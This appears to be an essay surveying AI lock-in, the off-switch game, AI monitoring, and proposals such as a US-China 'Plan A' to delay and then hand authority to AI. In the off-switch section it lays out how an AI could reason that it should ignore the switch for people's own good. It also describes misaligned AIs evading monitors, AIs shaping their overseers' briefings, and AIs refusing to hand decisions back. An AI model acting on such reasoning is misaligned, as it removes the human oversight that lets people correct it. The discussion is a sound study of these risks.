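People can lose the power to take decisions back without anyone intending it, but in deliberate lock-in somebody designs the arrangement to be permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make such designs work for the first time. Regimes have always changed eventually because rulers die, heirs disagree and officials drift away from what the founders intended. An AI could store the founders' values exactly, keep copies in many places, and correct any copy that differed from the others. If it also controlled enough force, the regime might last for millions of years. This assumes that the AI reliably acts on the stored values, so deliberate lock-in requires much the same solution to alignment as a good handover does.

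People who have drifted into dependence on an AI can recover if it cooperates. They could retrain officials over ten years and take back one department at a time. An AI built for lock-in would be designed to refuse requests to hand decisions back. *Three Thoughts on Civilisational Handoff* suggests that AIs might return decisions to people on their own initiative. One possible reason is security, since a thief who copied an AI could run the copy to study how it would respond, which nobody can do with a human minister. The essay therefore advises against dismantling human institutions during a handover.

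Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. A company that sells AI to the ministry benefits if the officials' training lapses, and it can let that happen by saying nothing.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, shows when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI in the model wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

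Suppose an AI is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows whether the action is good will allow it if it is good and switch the AI off if it is bad, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off. It has a reason to ask because it is uncertain. If it were sure the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

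Now suppose that the person gets it wrong with probability e, whether by blocking a good action or by permitting a bad one. Asking her is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

The value of asking her falls to zero when her error rate, e, is 3/7, or about 43%. If she errs more often than that, asking her is worse than leaving the AI off. Letting this AI act alone is still worth −2, which is also worse than leaving it off.

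If a more reliable AI makes good proposals 90% of the time, acting at once is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11e.

| Person's error rate | Value of asking, 60% of proposals good | Value of asking, 90% of proposals good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 18% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 43% | 0 | 4.3 |
| 50% | −1 | 3.5 |
| Best option without asking | 0 (switch off) | 7 (act at once) |

With the better AI, human control stops being useful once people's error rate reaches about 18%, and beyond that the best option is to let the AI act. As AI improves, people will probably understand less of what they approve, so their error rate will rise while the highest error rate at which their control is still useful falls. An AI that reasoned this way would eventually conclude that it should ignore the switch for people's own good.

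The value of asking people depends on which mistakes they make, though. With the original AI, if a is the chance of permitting a bad action and b the chance of blocking a good one, asking is worth 6 − 6b − 8a. A minister who signs everything permits every bad action and blocks no good ones, so asking her is worth −2, the same as not asking. A minister who refuses whatever she can't follow might block half of the good actions but permit only 5% of the bad ones, and asking her is still worth 2.6. Officials who understand less can therefore keep their veto useful by refusing more, if they can do without the good proposals they reject, but a firm or country with less cautious competitors may not be able to.

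The model assumes that the AI shares the person's aims. A misaligned AI would have no reason to protect the switch, except to avoid suspicion. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that even an AI built on these principles can go wrong if its programmers give it mistaken assumptions about what people value. The model also treats the person's error rate as fixed, but a real AI would write the briefing she uses to make her decision.

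The calculation also assumes that switching off has a value of zero. If society depends on the AI, switching off might be worth −15, and asking a perfectly informed person would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. That is only 2 points better than acting at once, compared with 8 before. If switching off were as bad as the worst action, the switch would have no value, however well the person understood the choice.

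### Tools, monitors and competitors

One way to keep this power is to avoid building AI capable of exercising authority. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for preventing the development of superintelligence and building AI tools instead. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes may be superhuman at that task, but it has no wider abilities and doesn't start anything by itself. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power used for AI and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

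The main objection to Aguirre's limits is that they would give up the work that only autonomous systems can do. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because waiting for a person is slow. A user can also turn an adviser into an agent with a short program that carries out whatever it recommends. Companies already sell AI that writes and runs software with little supervision, so the limits would have to take away products that people use. They might also protect less than Aguirre hopes. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* remarks that if a president makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings, this looks a lot like handing them over.

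Boaz Barak would accept more capable systems and have other AIs review what they do and pass anything suspicious to people. He also hopes that aligned AIs, with people's support, could stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Monitoring takes extra computing power and adds some delay. The main objection is that the monitors might share the faults of the systems they monitor, or fall behind them.

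Monitors are likely to fall behind if progress is fast. Suppose they miss 1% of dangerous actions, and the number of actions that AIs take doubles every four months. After a year AIs take eight times as many actions, so monitors must cut their miss rate to about 0.13% to keep the number of missed dangerous actions constant. After two years the rate must be under 0.02%. Barak thinks that people will lose control on the present path, which is why his plan needs a limit on the rate of progress.

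Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, hopes that many competing AIs will keep one another in check. If no system or owner is much stronger than the rest, each has rivals with a reason to expose its abuses and resist its attempts to dominate. Another reader, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, draws a comparison with the employees of a large company. Together they could destroy the company, but they have separate interests and little to gain from doing so, so the shareholders don't worry even without watching them closely.

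The drawback of this approach is that competition pushes people to delegate. The main objection is that rivals can make deals with one another. Russia, Prussia and Austria competed fiercely in the eighteenth century and distrusted one another, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves, because each could gain more from a share of it than from defending it. AIs would have less reason to make such a deal if people still had something to offer them, such as control of the power stations.

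### Refusing to build superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Because the ban would be conditional, signatories could still disagree about handing decisions over to AI if the conditions were met.

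The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, it calls on governments to halt AI development because it expects human extinction if they don't. Supporters of a halt have also described how it could work without every country signing. The members of a coalition that controlled advanced chips and the factories that make them would stop their own projects, inspect one another's data centres and refuse to supply anyone outside it. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing for safe uses.

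A halt would preserve human authority without requiring anyone to align or supervise a superintelligence. It would also delay any help superintelligence might give people with cancer, perhaps until it is too late for them. Critics object most strongly that an agreement to halt would have to hold for as long as the danger lasted, while better chips and algorithms made a secret project cheaper every year.

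### A delay with a way back

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, proposes a temporary agreement between the American and Chinese governments. Its announcement presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when a race would otherwise have produced it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

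Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to see what the other is doing. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Then they move nearly all of them to sites where both countries have inspectors and monitoring equipment. The scenario estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to develop.

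Within these limits, AI companies keep competing but publish their research methods, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. These AIs work in heavily guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries check their work. Huge numbers of them study alignment. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone.

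Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, and New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. The hidden 1.5% of chips could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Eventually, a university's computers might be enough to train one.

The delay also creates a danger, because the world keeps making chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one, and would go faster. Plan A therefore requires the countries to destroy data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. Each government could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. They could also build on foreign soil, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy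 the other's data centres without killing anyone or attacking the other's homeland. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

This proposal deserves credit for including a physical way to reverse course, which few AI proposals do. But it reverses only part of what happens in the scenario. Ten years of published research would remain after the chips were destroyed, and it would let the surviving chips do far more than they could in 2029. Destroying chips also wouldn't bring back the jobs that most American workers had lost years before. By then the data centres would be producing most of the economy's output, so each year of growth would make using the switch more damaging, as in the off-switch game when society depends on the AI. A government might then tolerate a good deal of cheating before it destroyed its own people's income.

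### The handover in 2040

The scenario still ends with a handover, but only once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. In the best case, researchers have by then replaced today's systems with a more mathematical kind whose alignment they can prove. 80,000 Hours reports that, under the plan, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040.

Alexander describes the government that follows as having two layers. The AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of overthrowing a government or starting a war. People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If one of them attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. This resembles Alexander's idea of AI soldiers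 that guard democracy, extended to relations between countries.

The AIs that receive this authority aren't yet superintelligent. Alexander thinks that proving a superintelligence safe is harder than proving a human-expert-level AI safe, and that the AIs themselves should decide when they have succeeded. In the scenario, they begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but he says this is partly to keep the story moving. He would let them take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure. The superintelligences then help plan humanity's future in consultation with human governments.

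The means of reversal that protected the countries from each other would probably not work after this point. An AI with the final say over weapons could stop anyone from destroying its data centres, so people could take back the sovereignty layer only if it agreed. That makes the handover permanent in the sense that matters most, even though elections continue. Defenders of the handover can reply that an AI guardian could not protect people from a president who had the power to dismiss it.

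The requirement of near-certainty before any handover also conflicts with the reasons for hurry, since the proposal predicts that the deal will become more fragile with time. A government that was 90% sure of its AIs in 2040, and feared that the deal would collapse in 2041, would be under great pressure to treat 90% as enough.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

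### Objections to Plan A

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the project, calls the scenario an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard to tell what its authors want from what they expect. He would prefer a far slower handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and the AIs take charge in 2040. Ngo doubts that most people could understand and agree to such a change in two years, even if the experts were right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees about the pace and says the authors do too. He defends the dates because a story needs them. Readers who see "2040" in the title may well read it as a deadline, though.

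*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it explains how each country could destroy the other's computing but says little about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AIs that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a bargain. The critique asks why any government would make its economy vulnerable to a rival without better rules. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add, that they would welcome a better proposal, and that even this arrangement would be better than the present situation.

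Kokotajlo expects something less formal than a treaty. In the interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while still spying on each other. Their alliance shows that enemies can cooperate closely against a common danger. But it fell apart within a few years of victory, which is less encouraging for Plan A because the plan needs more than a decade of cooperation.

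The critique also explains why the threat of destruction might work less well than it does with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the sign of a dangerous AI might be a disagreement among experts. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips could also gain an advantage if both sides lost theirs, which would tempt it to use the switch for reasons unrelated to safety.

The critique's other main concern is surveillance. By the 2030s, most thinking in the economy would pass through data centres that governments can inspect. The plan sets aside some computing for consumers whose conversations nobody stores, but by the critique's figures, fully protected computing is limited to a hundred thousand high-end chips, one for every million under ordinary monitoring. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and argued that surveillance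 would be worse if fewer companies and countries had advanced AI. Another commenter was unconvinced, arguing that any plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical version that leaves power with the governments in charge, and that those governments will choose between the two.

China may not want the deal. Its proponents expect China to accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. According to the critique, the American lead in AI is only about eight months and China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, so Chinese leaders may not think they need the deal. Mowshowitz reports a related argument that China would accept equality but not a permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He concedes that an agreement would be hard to find, but points out that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible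 before they were signed.

A reader of Mowshowitz's article doubts that the pause could hold, and thinks that millions of AIs as able as John von Neumann would produce a superintelligence within a few years, whatever the inspectors did. The project replied that permitted research would be under constant observation, and that a secret program had about a 10% chance of reaching even expert-level AI undetected before 2040. The project was much more worried about politics, and gave the deal a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then.

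### Whether every other plan is a handover or unstable

Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A, though he thinks it deserves serious work. He thinks every plan for living with superintelligence either puts AIs in charge, fails, or leads to something worse. The only exception he knows of is not building it. The plans above lend his view considerable support. Plan A ends in a handover, Barak's scheme needs a speed limit that nobody knows how to set, and tools and competing AIs both face strong pressure to become something else.

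But a ban on superintelligence may be unstable too. If it faced the same yearly risk of collapse as Plan A's deal, which has an even chance of surviving from about 2029 to 2040, it would have only about a 4% chance of lasting 50 years. MIRI's supporters could fairly reply that a halt would be more stable than that deal. The stock of chips would not have to grow, governments could dismantle some of the factories, and inspectors could spot forbidden research more easily if there were little legal research to hide it in. These advantages might greatly reduce the yearly risk but wouldn't eliminate it, so Mowshowitz's exception differs from the other plans only in degree.

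His argument also uses "handover" too broadly. If people have handed over control whenever AIs could overpower them by all acting together, then almost any economy that runs on AI qualifies. The reader who compared AIs to a company's employees warns that this definition lets someone defend the modest claim that AIs could take over if they all conspired, and then conclude that a really dangerous handover is inevitable. A country where AIs do most of the work, but where many separate systems check one another and voters can replace any of them, is taking a risk. It has still kept the power to take decisions back, which people under a single permanent AI ruler would have lost.

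An unstable arrangement can be worth having if people use the time it gives them. Plan A's deal only has to survive until the alignment research is finished, and people could replace a monitoring system after five years if it would fail in ten. Whether they have time to correct failures depends on how fast AI improves. Ngo expects AI companies to gain power gradually over one or two decades, and if he is right, governments could correct several failed arrangements in that time. If METR's doubling at Anthropic is the start of an intelligence explosion, governments might not have time to correct even one.

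None of these answers describes people remaining in charge of a superintelligence indefinitely. Barak's proposal comes closest, but he would first have to find a way to set its speed limit.
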